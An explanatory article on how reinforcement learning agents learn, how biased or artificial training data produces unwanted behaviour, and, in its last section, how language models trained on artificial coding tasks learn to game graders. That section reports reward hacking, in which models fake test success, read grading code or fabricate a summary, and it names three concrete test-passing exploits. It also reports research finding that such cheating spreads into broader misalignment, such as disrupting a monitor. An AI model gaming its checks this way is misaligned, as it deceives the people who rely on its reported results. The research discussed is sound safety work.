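# Training-data bias in reinforcement learning and how to trace an agent's actions to the experience behind them

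## How does a reinforcement learning agent learn, and why does it need so much data?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to act by trial and error, without being shown the correct actions. The agent tries something and receives a numerical score for the result, and a training algorithm then makes the actions that led to high scores more likely. Such agents have played Go at a superhuman level and learned to control nuclear fusion reactions. Companies now use the same methods to train language models to follow instructions and solve mathematics problems.

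A reinforcement learning agent's behaviour depends on the experience it trained on, and much of that experience may not come from the real world. For example, a warehouse robot may have practised almost entirely in a simulator where the floor is never wet. A systematic gap like this between training and use is called *training-data bias*. When a trained agent does something odd, *training-data attribution* tries to identify which part of its training is responsible by measuring how much each training sample contributed to the behaviour. Understanding either idea requires knowing how an agent learns from samples.

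### The basic vocabulary

Suppose a delivery robot drives into a building, passes two junctions and stops in one of four rooms. One room has a charger, which the robot can reach by turning left and then right, but it doesn't have this information.

The *state* is the agent's situation, here the junction it has reached. An *action* is a left or right turn. The *reward* is a number the agent receives after each action, 1 if the robot enters the room with the charger and 0 otherwise. The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each state. Before training, it gives left and right about equal probability.

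An *experience*, or *record*, is one stored step, consisting of the state, the action, the reward and the next state. The whole sequence of steps from one attempt is a *trajectory*, usually called a *rollout* when the agent is a language model. The *return* is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory. In long tasks, this sum usually discounts later rewards, so that a reward *k* steps away is multiplied by γ^*k*, with γ slightly below 1. The building is small enough that we can ignore discounting.

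The *value* of a state is the average return the policy earns from that state. The coin-flipping robot finds the charger in one attempt out of four, so the first junction has value 1/4. After a correct left turn, it finds the charger half the time, so the junction it reaches has value 1/2. The *advantage* of an action is how much better it is than the policy's average in the same state. For the left turn, that is 1/2 − 1/4 = +1/4. For the right turn, which leads only to empty rooms, it is 0 − 1/4 = −1/4. A robot that knew these numbers would know where to turn. In practice, it has to estimate them from trajectories, which causes most of the difficulty.

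### Learning from a record

Q-learning keeps an estimate *Q(s,a)* of the return that follows if the agent takes action *a* in state *s* and picks the best actions from then on. After each step it corrects the estimate:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\right]$$

Here *r* is the reward just received, *s′* is the next state, and α, the learning rate, is a number between 0 and 1. The update adds the reward to the discounted estimate for the best action in the next state, then moves the old estimate part of the way towards that sum.

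If α = 1/2 and every estimate starts at 0, the estimate for the robot's last turn rises to 1/2 the first time it finds the charger. The estimate for its first turn stays at 0, because the estimates at the next junction were still 0 when the robot made that turn. The next time it turns left at the first junction, that estimate rises to 1/4. The estimates spread backwards only one junction per visit, so learning is slow when the route has two hundred junctions instead of two.

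In 2015, researchers at DeepMind replaced the table of estimates with a neural network that read the screen of an Atari games console. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015) report in *From Pixels to Actions* that this agent, the deep Q-network (DQN), beat earlier machine learning methods on 43 of 49 games, using the same network design and settings for every game.

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. Write θ for the network's parameters and π_θ(*a*|*s*) for the probability that the policy gives to action *a* in state *s*. The update is

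$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat A_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$$

The term with ∇ is the direction to move the parameters to make the action just taken more probable. Multiplying it by the estimated advantage Â makes actions that turned out better than average more likely and the rest less likely. Dividing the sum by *N* averages these products over a batch of *N* records.

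### PPO and GRPO

Records are expensive, so one would like to take several gradient steps on the same batch. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, observed that doing this with the plain update often wrecks the policy. Their method, PPO, limits how much any record can gain from a change. Let ρ be the new probability of an action divided by the probability it had when the agent collected the data. PPO maximises

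$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \min\left(\rho_i \hat A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_i\right)$$

with ε at, say, 0.2. Suppose the policy gave the left turn a probability of 0.5 and the estimated advantage is positive. Raising the probability improves the objective until it reaches 0.6. Past that point the clipped term is flat and the record stops pushing. With a negative advantage the push ends at 0.4. The minimum is there for the case where the policy has drifted the wrong way on a record, and then the full loss still counts.

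Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robot tasks, with a million time steps each. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The average score was 0.82 with clipping at 0.2 and −0.39 without any limit. The negative average was mostly due to one task, a running half-cheetah, where training left the policy far worse than the random one it started from.

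PPO works in rounds. Several copies of the agent run the current policy and fill a buffer with records, the algorithm makes a few passes over the buffer, and then the next round starts with new data. A second network, which predicts the value of each state, helps estimate the advantages. Each record in the buffer holds the state, action and reward, plus the log-probability of the action when it was taken, the predicted value and the estimated advantage (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *A Snapshot of Influence*).

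Language models make that second network awkward. For them the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and an action is the choice of the next token, a word or piece of a word. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, points out that the value network is typically about as large as the policy itself. It is also hard to train, since the reward usually arrives only at the last token. The paper's alternative, group relative policy optimization or GRPO, drops the value network. The model makes a group of attempts at the same question, and each attempt *i* gets the advantage

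$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose a model makes 16 attempts, and 4 of them earn a reward of 1 while the others earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each correct attempt a score of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. In the basic version, every token in an attempt receives the same score, so the update also reinforces any pointless detour in a correct solution. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping and adds a penalty (the KL term) for moving too far from a reference copy of the model.

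*Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes that if all the attempts at a question succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and the question contributes to training only through the penalty. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds that GRPO often uses far more attempts per question than older methods, because an attempt's score is meaningful only relative to the scores of the other attempts.

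### Online data, offline data and the replay buffer

PPO and GRPO are *online* methods, in which the agent keeps collecting data as it learns. *Offline* reinforcement learning uses a fixed dataset, such as the logs of human drivers or of an older controller, and the agent can't try anything the logs don't contain. Q-learning can work in either setting because its update needs only the state, action, reward and next state, regardless of which policy chose the action.

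DQN used this freedom to learn more from its own data. It was an online agent that kept a fixed number of its most recent steps in a *replay buffer* and learned by repeatedly drawing random samples from them. In the building, once the robot has found the charger, replaying the stored record of its first turn raises that estimate without any more driving. Kumaran and Hassabis report that performance fell severely when they switched replay off.

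Training an agent offline before letting it improve online helps only if the algorithm can use the old data well. Ball (2023), in *Effective offline training and efficient online adaptation*, warns that a simple version of this approach can need more new interaction than training from scratch.

### Why it takes so many samples

If the building has twenty junctions, it has 2^20 = 1,048,576 rooms and still only one charger, so a robot that flips a coin at each junction finds the charger once in 1,048,576 attempts on average. Until then every return is 0, and the robot learns nothing from either update. At a minute per attempt, the expected wait is about two years of nonstop driving. Even after that many attempts, there is a 37% chance that the robot still hasn't found the charger.

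The figure is so large because the probabilities multiply, and for the same reason it drops quickly once the policy is a little better than chance. A robot that gets 60% of its turns right succeeds about once in 27,000 attempts, while one that gets 90% right succeeds about once in eight. This is a large part of why reinforcement learning works at all on language models, which earlier training has already taught to succeed some of the time.

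A reward does not show which steps earned it. In the small building, suppose the agent makes a crude estimate of the advantage of its first turn by subtracting 1/4 from the return. The correct first turn, left, gets +3/4 if the agent then turns right, but −1/4 if it turns left again. These average to the true advantage, +1/4, but half of these attempts push the agent away from a correct turn. The agent has to average over many attempts to correct this, which is slow because halving the noise in an average takes four times as many independent samples. Hu and colleagues mention the practical symptoms of high variance, results that differ between training runs, and often millions of interactions before an agent settles.

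Rewarding the agent after every correct turn would remove most of the difficulty, since it would then find the whole route through the large building in at most twenty attempts. But someone has to know the route to give such rewards, and for hard problems nobody may know it. *DeepSeekMath* explored a substitute, a second model that scores each step of a solution. A year later, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reported that the company had given up learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it found them prone to *reward hacking*, where a policy raises its score without doing the task better. The reward again depended on the final answer, with a second component for correct formatting.

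The agent also needs samples to look for rewards it hasn't found yet. Suppose a room near the entrance holds a weak charger worth 0.1. A policy that has found this room will go there more and more often, and the odds of reaching the good charger shrink with each update. To avoid this, the agent must keep trying actions that it currently rates as worse. Most of them really are worse, but the agent can't know in advance which ones will turn out better, so it has to use some of its samples on bad actions. PPO implementations often encourage this exploration by adding a bonus for randomness in the policy.

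Finally, the agent keeps needing new data because the policy-gradient formula averages over actions that the *current* policy takes, and after one update the records in the buffer come from the previous policy. PPO's ratio corrects for this only while the old and new policies stay close. *DeepSeekMath* updated its model only once after each round of sampling. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained purely by reinforcement learning on top of an existing language model, the company generated 8,192 attempts at a time, split them into 16 batches and went through them once, so even a solution thousands of tokens long contributed to only one gradient step. Replay wastes less data, but its old records may also describe situations that the improved agent no longer encounters.

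### How much data agents use in practice

DeepMind trained DQN on 200 million frames of each Atari game, or more than 38 days of continuous play. The agent chose an action on every fourth frame, so it made 50 million decisions per game. Across all 49 games, the total was 9.8 billion frames, or about 5.2 years of play.

A decade later, *DeepSeek-R1* gives enough detail to make a similar count for a language model. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question, which comes to about 5.3 million attempts. Each attempt is a whole solution, so an average of only a thousand tokens per attempt would mean over five billion token choices. The length limit was 32,768 tokens at first and 65,536 towards the end, so a single score for the answer might have to cover tens of thousands of choices. Training still raised the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics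 competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model needed some initial success, because GRPO would have had nothing to compare if every attempt had failed.

Researchers have greatly reduced the amount of data agents need to learn games. The usual test is the Atari 100k benchmark, which *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) describes as 26 games with 400,000 frames each. That is 100,000 decisions per game, or just under two hours of play, and one five-hundredth of the data DQN had.

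Many of the agents that do well on so little data use a *world model*, a network that learns from past play to predict the next observation and reward. The policy can then practise on these predictions. According to the survey *World Models* (2026), SimPLe was the first agent to show that this works at scale from screen images. It alternated between collecting 6,400 real frames and training its policy on 16,000 imagined rollouts. At 100,000 steps, it scored 2.1 times as high as Rainbow, a strong descendant of DQN.

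Later agents have done much better on the same budget. *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) reports a score of 110.4% using a single model for all 26 games, on a scale where random play is 0% and a human player is 100%. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* reports that the best result as of July 2025 came from EfficientZero V2, which searches through possible moves before it acts. The same paper also highlights BBF, which saves data without a world model, or learned simulation, by using techniques such as periodically resetting its network.

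The "human level in two hours" result has limits. The score is pooled over 26 games, so it can hide poor play on some of them. *Simple, Good, Fast* (2025) notes that the games are also deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same result, which isn't true of traffic. And an agent with a world model still does an enormous amount of practice, but most of it happens inside the model's predictions. According to *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (2026), this works only if the model closely reproduces the real environment.

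Outside video games, even 100,000 decisions can be too many. Ball gives the example of trials where a person has to reset the task after each failure. A car that learned to drive by trial and error would hurt people long before it drove well. Ball observes that deep reinforcement learning has had its main successes where agents could interact with their environment a great deal, often through a simulator. Developers therefore take most of the experience from simulators, from logs left by people or earlier agents, or from tasks built for training, such as DeepSeek's mathematics questions, whose answers a program can check. These sources can supply the millions of samples the algorithms need, but they differ from the world the agent will work in, and the agent may learn those differences along with the task.

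## How does unrealistic training data produce unwanted behaviour?

*Training-data bias* is a systematic difference between training and use, which can be in the situations, consequences or rewards that the records contain. The warehouse robot's simulator may leave out wet floors, or include them but give the wheels too much grip. Either way, the robot learns to drive too fast on water. More practice in the same simulator doesn't reduce this difference, although it does average out random noise in the records.

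### A wrong reward is a different fault

An agent can also misbehave after training on realistic data if its designers rewarded the wrong thing. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the standard example, an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route and nothing directly for progress around the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly hit the same three targets, timing each pass for when they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% more than human players.

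This agent's training data was accurate. It practised in the same game that it played afterwards, with the same reappearing targets and the same scoring. The unwanted behaviour came from OpenAI's mistaken assumption that a high score would mean finishing the race. More practice in CoastRunners would only have made the agent better at circling.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) provides a simple check that usually distinguishes a faulty reward from biased data, which is to score the bad behaviour with the training reward. The circling boat scores very well, whereas an agent misled by biased data scores badly. The check can fail when the reward is a rough substitute for the intended goal that works only in the training situations, because the agent then has both problems.

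### Actions the data never tried

A log contains only the actions somebody took, but the Q-learning update takes a maximum over all actions at the next state, so it also needs value estimates for actions nobody tried.

Suppose the delivery robot learns from a fixed log in which the driver always turned left at a certain junction. In the log, turning left is worth 5. The robot's network also estimates a value for turning right, because it outputs a number for any action. That estimate happens to be 10, and the log has no record of a right turn that could correct it. Turning right is actually worth 1.

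The step that brought the robot to this junction earned no reward itself. Without discounting, its estimate should be 5, but each update moves it towards max(5, 10) = 10. With a learning rate of 1/2, an estimate that starts at 5 rises to 7.5, then 8.75, and so on towards 10. The error then spreads to the estimates for earlier steps, and the robot turns right at the junction.

An online agent could make the same mistake, but it would then turn right, receive a reward of 1 and lower its estimate. An offline agent never gets a record that would correct its estimate. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) call this *extrapolation error* in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*. They point out that an online agent may even benefit from it, since an estimate that is too high leads it to explore something new.

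The network's errors on unseen actions can go either way, but the maximum favours the ones that are too high. Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, describe how the errors then spread:

$$\zeta_k(s,a) \le \delta_k(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\zeta_{k-1}(s',a')\right]$$

Here ζ_k is the total error of an estimate after *k* rounds of updates, and δ_k is the new error that round *k* adds. The rest of the total is error from the next state's estimate, multiplied by the discount factor γ. If each round adds at most δ, the total can grow to δ/(1−γ), which is a hundred times δ when γ is 0.99.

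Kumar and colleagues showed the effect on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. They trained an agent on a fixed dataset of an expert's runs, using soft actor-critic (SAC), a relative of Q-learning with a separate policy network. The agent's returns were negative while its value estimates were enormous. Kumar (2020) reports in *Data-driven deep reinforcement learning* that the agent failed with both 10,000 and 100,000 samples. More data normally cures overfitting, so overfitting probably wasn't the cause. Unseen actions would explain the failure at both sizes, because more expert runs mostly add more expert actions.

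Fujimoto and colleagues designed a stricter test on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Two agents used the same algorithm and trained on identical data for a million steps, but only one chose the actions. The passive agent did much worse in every trial. When the active agent overestimated an action, it could try that action and the result went into the shared data, but the passive agent's own overestimates were never tested. The passive agent also did badly when trained on a million steps collected with a lot of random noise in the actions, which was meant to give wide coverage. In *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019), the offline algorithms of the time did worse on several Atari games than both an online DQN and the policy that had collected the data.

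Those results are now out of date. Later offline methods keep the policy close to recorded actions or deliberately lower the estimates for unfamiliar ones, but they still have trouble with long tasks. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) trained four standard offline methods on up to a billion transitions from simulated robots. None solved all four tasks, and all failed completely on the hardest, which involved moving eight cubes.

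Park and colleagues made the coverage ample on purpose, so missing coverage doesn't explain this failure. They attribute it to errors in the estimates that build up over long chains of updates, and methods that shortened the chain did much better. However, *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that cutting experience into short segments can make good and bad policies look the same, even with unlimited data. Filling the gaps in a dataset therefore removes one cause of failure, but an agent with full coverage can still learn the wrong values.

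### Regularities that hold only in training

Training data can also mislead an agent even when it contains every action the agent needs. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts at the far left of a level and must reach a coin at the far right without hitting an obstacle. The coin is the only source of reward. A program generates the levels, so researchers can supply any number of different ones.

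Langosco and colleagues trained agents with PPO on such levels and then tested them on levels where the coin was placed randomly. The agents still ran, jumped and dodged well, but generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*, where an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but acts as if it had a different goal.

The reward was correct throughout. But in training, "get the coin" and "run to the right-hand end" produced the same behaviour and earned the same reward, so the reward could not favour one over the other. Which one the agent learned depended on which was easier for the network to learn. Generating more levels of the same kind would not have helped, because the levels already varied in other ways and the coin would still have been at the right-hand end of each one.

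Training on a small number of levels in which the two rules conflicted helped. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels, the agents did far better on the altered test levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

I wouldn't read 2% as a general rule, and neither would the maze experiments of Langosco and colleagues support one.

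In one example, a mouse learned to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner, and it kept going to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Placing the cheese anywhere within a region around the corner during training helped, but the mouse kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

A success rate alone can hide the problem. In the replication *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels collected the coin in 59.13% of the altered levels. The coin often lies in the agent's way, so the agent can collect it without seeking it. A baseline agent, included to show how often this happens, collected it in 55.50% of levels. The 3.63-point difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

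It is also hard to tell exactly which rule an agent has learned. Langosco and colleagues replaced the wall at the end of the level with one the agent could walk through. The value network's estimates were highest just in front of the wall, where the coin had always been, but the agent's policy took it through the wall in all 114 cases. The two networks had trained on the same experience and learned different wrong rules.

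A regularity in the training data can mislead an agent even if it is imperfect or unrelated to position. In another of their games, the agent earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys, although half of them were useless.

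### Simulators with the wrong consequences

In CoinRun, every action had its true effect, but a simulator of the real world can get the effects wrong. For example, tyres may grip too well, motors may respond without delay, and simulated drivers may brake whenever someone cuts in. Engineers call the overall difference between simulation and reality the *reality gap*.

Suppose a simulated car earns a reward of 1 for a successful merge and loses 100 for a collision, and every simulated driver gives way. Cutting in is then worth 1 in the simulator, so the car will learn to do it, and further practice there will only strengthen the habit. If one real driver in fifty doesn't give way, cutting in on a real road is worth 0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 100 = −1.02 on average.

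Training also tends to steer the policy towards such errors. When a simulator makes an action look worse than it is, the policy avoids that action and misses an opportunity, but when it makes an action look better, the policy uses it more and more. If a mistake in the contact physics lets a simulated robot gain extra speed by dragging its foot a certain way, the robot might build its whole gait around that. Q-learning favours overestimates in the same way because it takes the maximum over estimated action values. The result can look like the boat race, but the robot would lose its extra speed on a real floor, whereas the boat would still earn its points in the real game.

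A log can act like a faulty simulator too. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that Q-learning with a table of estimates, trained on a fixed log, converges to the best values for the world the log describes, where each outcome is as likely as its share of the records. If one driver in fifty won't give way to a car cutting in, there is still a 67% chance that a log with only twenty such cases shows every driver giving way. Cutting in is then safe in the world the log describes. A longer log would help with this problem, unlike a longer run of a faulty simulator.

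The usual response to the reality gap is *domain randomisation*. Developers vary the friction, weights, delays or drivers' habits from one simulated episode to the next, so that the policy can't rely on any single setting. They hope the real world will then look like one more variation. This works only for the properties they thought to vary, and only if the range includes the real value. A policy trained to cope with every level of friction in the range may also drive more cautiously than the real road requires.

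*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) identifies a further limit of domain randomisation, which trains for the best *average* result and so gives little weight to rare settings. In a hypothetical version of CoinRun where 1% of levels have the coin away from the end, an agent that always runs right and fails only on those levels would get 99% of the possible reward. Training that stops slightly short of the best average could easily leave this behaviour unchanged.

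The alternative is to minimise the worst *regret*, the difference between the best possible return in a setting and the return the policy gets. The agent that always runs right has the largest possible regret on the unusual levels, so training concentrates on them. The paper proves that goal misgeneralization can survive approximate training for the average but not approximate training for the worst regret. In its grid-world experiments, domain randomisation produced agents with the wrong goal. Current methods that choose levels by regret were more robust, though they didn't always find the policy that minimises the worst regret. Rare variations can be enough, as in the CoinRun result with 2% of levels, but the proof shows why a developer can't rely on them.

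### What logs leave out

Logs from real drivers or robots avoid a simulator's errors but have their own. A log may record everything the driver saw and did, but not why the driver did it. This is a problem for *behavioural cloning*, which trains a policy to predict the recorded action in each state and often serves as a starting point or a constraint for reinforcement learning.

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, give the example of a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. A policy that sees the dashboard can predict braking very well from the light. On the road it brakes only if the light is already on, so it doesn't brake for a pedestrian. A policy that can't see the dashboard has to learn from the pedestrian and drives better. The pedestrian was in the recorded images all along. As the survey *Causal Machine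 Learning* (2022) also stresses, what the learner lacks is the knowledge of which inputs caused the action.

A model can predict a driver's logged actions accurately just by repeating the previous action. Suppose a log has 1,000 steps and the driver brakes in ten separate periods of ten steps each. The rule "do whatever you did on the last step" is wrong only when a braking period starts or ends, which happens 20 times, so it is 98% accurate. But a car that follows this rule and starts without braking will never brake.

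de Haan and colleagues tested this on two control tasks and three Atari games by adding the expert's previous action to the input. With the extra information, the policies needed many more demonstrations to do equally well, or failed altogether. In Pong, the policy with the extra input predicted held-out expert actions *better* and played worse. Testing on held-out records couldn't reveal the problem, because those records contained the same correlation.

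They also reproduce results from an earlier driving study in a realistic video game, which compared policies with and without access to the car's past positions:

| Policy | Prediction error (perplexity) | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With history | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 6.49 ± 5.72 |
| Without history | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 ± 0.78 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

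The policy with history predicted the recorded driving better but covered about half the distance and had roughly twice as many collisions. The spread in collisions is wide, so the size of that difference is uncertain.

De Haan and colleagues train policies that rely on different subsets of the inputs, then either try them out or ask the expert about the states where they disagree. On the two control tasks, tens of trial episodes were enough to find the inputs that mattered. A purely offline learner can't run such trials, so *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) uses only recorded data to address the special case where the policy copies its previous action. Researchers are still working on the general problem. *GABRIL* (2025), for example, uses recordings of where people looked to steer the policy towards the relevant parts of the image.

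When recording stops also affects which experiences the data includes. Safety drivers take over before a crash, and robot trials end when the robot falls, so the log contains few of the consequences that the agent most needs to avoid. Surprisingly, this can help the agent learn. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates this in a small grid with a key to reach and lava to avoid. Recordings stopped early if the agent touched the lava and otherwise ran to the end of the episode. The researchers then replaced the true rewards with zeros, random numbers or the negatives of the true rewards. An offline agent still learned to reach the key in all three cases.

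The agent used a *pessimistic* algorithm, which assigns the lowest possible value to anything the data doesn't cover. This is a standard defence against overestimating unseen actions. The algorithm treats a recording that breaks off early as the worst possible outcome, so the agent favours paths that the data follows for a long time. In this grid, the longest paths were the ones to the key, because the agent could stay there indefinitely. Behavioural cloning on the same data failed.

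Li and colleagues trained about 16,000 agents to find out how general the effect is. It was strong on several datasets for Hopper and a two-legged walker, where a fall ends the episode, so long recordings are good ones. On HalfCheetah, every episode lasts 1,000 steps, so length doesn't distinguish good recordings from bad ones, and agents trained with wrong rewards mostly did no better than the policy that collected the data. The effect was also weaker on more varied datasets, because they contained many ways to survive without doing the task well.

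A good score on one of these benchmarks is therefore poor evidence that an agent has learned from its rewards. Li and colleagues suggest training a second agent on deliberately wrong rewards to see how much of the score remains. They also warn that the way recordings are selected can produce behaviour the designer doesn't want. For example, if recordings stopped at the moment of success but weren't marked as successes, a pessimistic agent might learn to avoid succeeding, whatever its rewards.

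### Bias that the agent creates for itself

An online agent collects its own training data rather than learning from an outside log, so its early behaviour affects what it learns from later. A robot that settles for a weak charger near the entrance soon fills its replay buffer with trips to that charger. Even if the buffer also contains records of better behaviour, the agent may fail to use them.

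In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) use the term *primacy bias* for the tendency to overfit early experience at the expense of later learning. To study an extreme case, they let a SAC agent collect 100 records of a simulated four-legged robot, updated it 100,000 times on those records, and then resumed normal training. The agent still hadn't recovered after almost a million new records.

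In a second experiment, Nikishin and colleagues trained an agent with nine updates per step, and it performed poorly. They then gave its replay buffer to a new agent with a fresh network, which learned quickly and came close to the best possible performance. The first agent had therefore collected adequate data but couldn't learn from it, because the early data had too much effect. This makes the primacy bias a borderline case of training-data bias.

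Part of the imbalance comes from replay itself. If an agent draws β records per step at random from a buffer that keeps everything, it draws any given record β/*n* times on average when the buffer holds *n*. The first record is there from the start, so over *N* steps its expected total is

$$\beta\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{N}\right) \approx \beta\,(\ln N + 0.58)$$

An agent that draws 256 records per step for a million steps replays its first record about 3,700 times and a record from the halfway point about 177 times. *A Forget-and-Grow Strategy for Deep Reinforcement Learning Scaling in Continuous Control* (2025) proves more generally that the replay count for the earliest record grows at least in proportion to log *N*.

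Nikishin and colleagues' remedy was to periodically reset some or all of the network while keeping the buffer. On a set of simulated control tasks, this raised SAC's typical score from 501 to 656. The improvement shows that resets help, but it doesn't show that overfitting made them necessary.

Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, repeated the extreme experiment on a different task, with 1,000 early records and up to 100,000 updates. Their agents could recover, but slowly. During the early updates, the value estimates had become far too high even for actions in the buffer, which an agent that had only memorised its data would have got right. The estimates grew much less when the researchers kept the policy close to recorded actions, so errors on unseen actions are a likely trigger. A small change to the value network that limits the size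 of its internal signals let the agents start learning immediately.

The survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (late 2024) reported that research had moved away from early overfitting towards causes measurable inside the network, such as neurons that have stopped responding. Falzari and Sabatelli (2025), in *Fisher-Guided Selective Forgetting*, still attribute the problem to early experience. They change selected weights to reduce its influence, and their method outperformed their baselines on simulated control tasks. *A Forget-and-Grow Strategy* found that resets alone were not enough and also made the agent replay old records less often.

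Early experience can also limit the data an agent collects later. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) describes agents that receive heavy penalties for unsafe actions early in training. They become too cautious and explore less, so they rarely collect the data needed to learn which of the avoided actions are safe. Resetting the network is a poor remedy here because the agent also loses the caution it needs. In the paper's test with DQN, resets led to significantly more failures during training.

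## What happens when language models are trained on artificial tasks?

A language model that learns by reinforcement needs tasks that a computer can score thousands of times without waiting for a person. Ordinary work can seldom be scored this way. For example, a programmer's change to a payment system may look fine for a month before it fails, which is too late for a training signal. Developers therefore build artificial tasks, which serve roughly the same purpose for a language model as a simulator does for a robot and can mislead it in similar ways.

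### What a training environment contains

An *environment* for a language model usually has four parts. The task is a written instruction, such as a request to fix a bug. Tools let the model run commands or edit files in a *sandbox*, an isolated computer that the developer can discard afterwards. A grader, which may be a program or another language model, then turns the result into a reward.

In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) describe a programming environment of this kind. They took problems from programming competitions and removed those that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could solve in a single try. In the reward, they gave passing the tests a weight of 4 and writing the reasoning in the right format a weight of 1. They trained with a variant of GRPO.

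Suppose a model trained with these weights makes eight attempts at a hard problem, all in the right format. Seven are honest and fail, so they score 1 each. The eighth also fails, but it makes the test program report success and scores 5. The mean is 1.5 and the standard deviation is about 1.32, so the cheating attempt gets an advantage of about +2.65 and each honest one gets about −0.38. Any honest attempt that succeeded would have earned the same advantage as the cheating one, but on a hard problem there may be none, so the cheating attempt may be the only one the update can reinforce.

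Graders can be very easy to fool. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) gave models a set of small jobs but left the file for one of them empty. According to the prompt, the grading code would only check loosely that every job had an answer in the right format. In one attempt, Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the empty file, read the grading code and then wrote a summary of an article that didn't exist. The code gave it a high score, and the task had no reader who would rely on the summary, as there would be in an office.

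Artificial tasks also leave out the real consequences of side effects. If a model deletes a colleague's files while trying to pass the tests, its reward is still 5. Nobody loses any work, because the colleague exists only as a few lines of text and the sandbox is deleted afterwards. A designer can subtract points for deleted files, but has to think of each kind of damage in advance.

Reinforcement learning seems to make models exploit such gaps more often. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of openly available models, each pair being one model before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. In every pair, the later model exploited flaws in its tasks more often, by 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% on coding tasks and 43% on the others. Some of the increase probably reflects greater skill, since the earlier models sometimes couldn't get far enough into a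 task to cheat. It's also unclear from the comparison whether the later models had cheated successfully in training or whether the tendency carried over from tasks they had practiced honestly.

### Cheating that spreads

A model that fakes test results is a nuisance to programmers, but *emergent misalignment* is a larger worry. This is when training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated situations.

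In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, reported this effect in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They first taught a model about some exploits, either through its prompt or by training it on made-up documents describing them, such as blog posts and news articles. They then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training where those exploits worked. The model learned to use the exploits and went on to misbehave in tests unrelated to coding.

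Stopping the cheating, making the safety training more varied, and *inoculation prompting* each reduced the spread. Inoculation prompting leaves the exploits open but tells the model during training that using them is acceptable. The model still learns to cheat, but the cheating no longer goes against its instructions.

Outsiders couldn't check these results directly, because Anthropic's models and tasks are private. Golechha and colleagues repeated the experiment with four open models, two from the Olmo 3 family and two from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family. They wrote about 70,000 documents describing three exploits: an object that the computer treats as equal to any correct answer, a command that ends the program early with the code for success, and a settings file that changes how the tests run. They trained the models on these documents, briefly trained them to follow instructions, and then had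 them practise on the competition problems.

Both Olmo models learned to cheat this way, but neither GPT-OSS model did. The table gives the percentage of misaligned responses in each Olmo run, as judged by another language model. The judge counted only clear cases, such as deliberate harm or power-seeking, because the original judging had marked some gibberish and confused answers as misaligned.

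| Model and run | Average of six tests | Alignment questions | Disrupting a monitor | Framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
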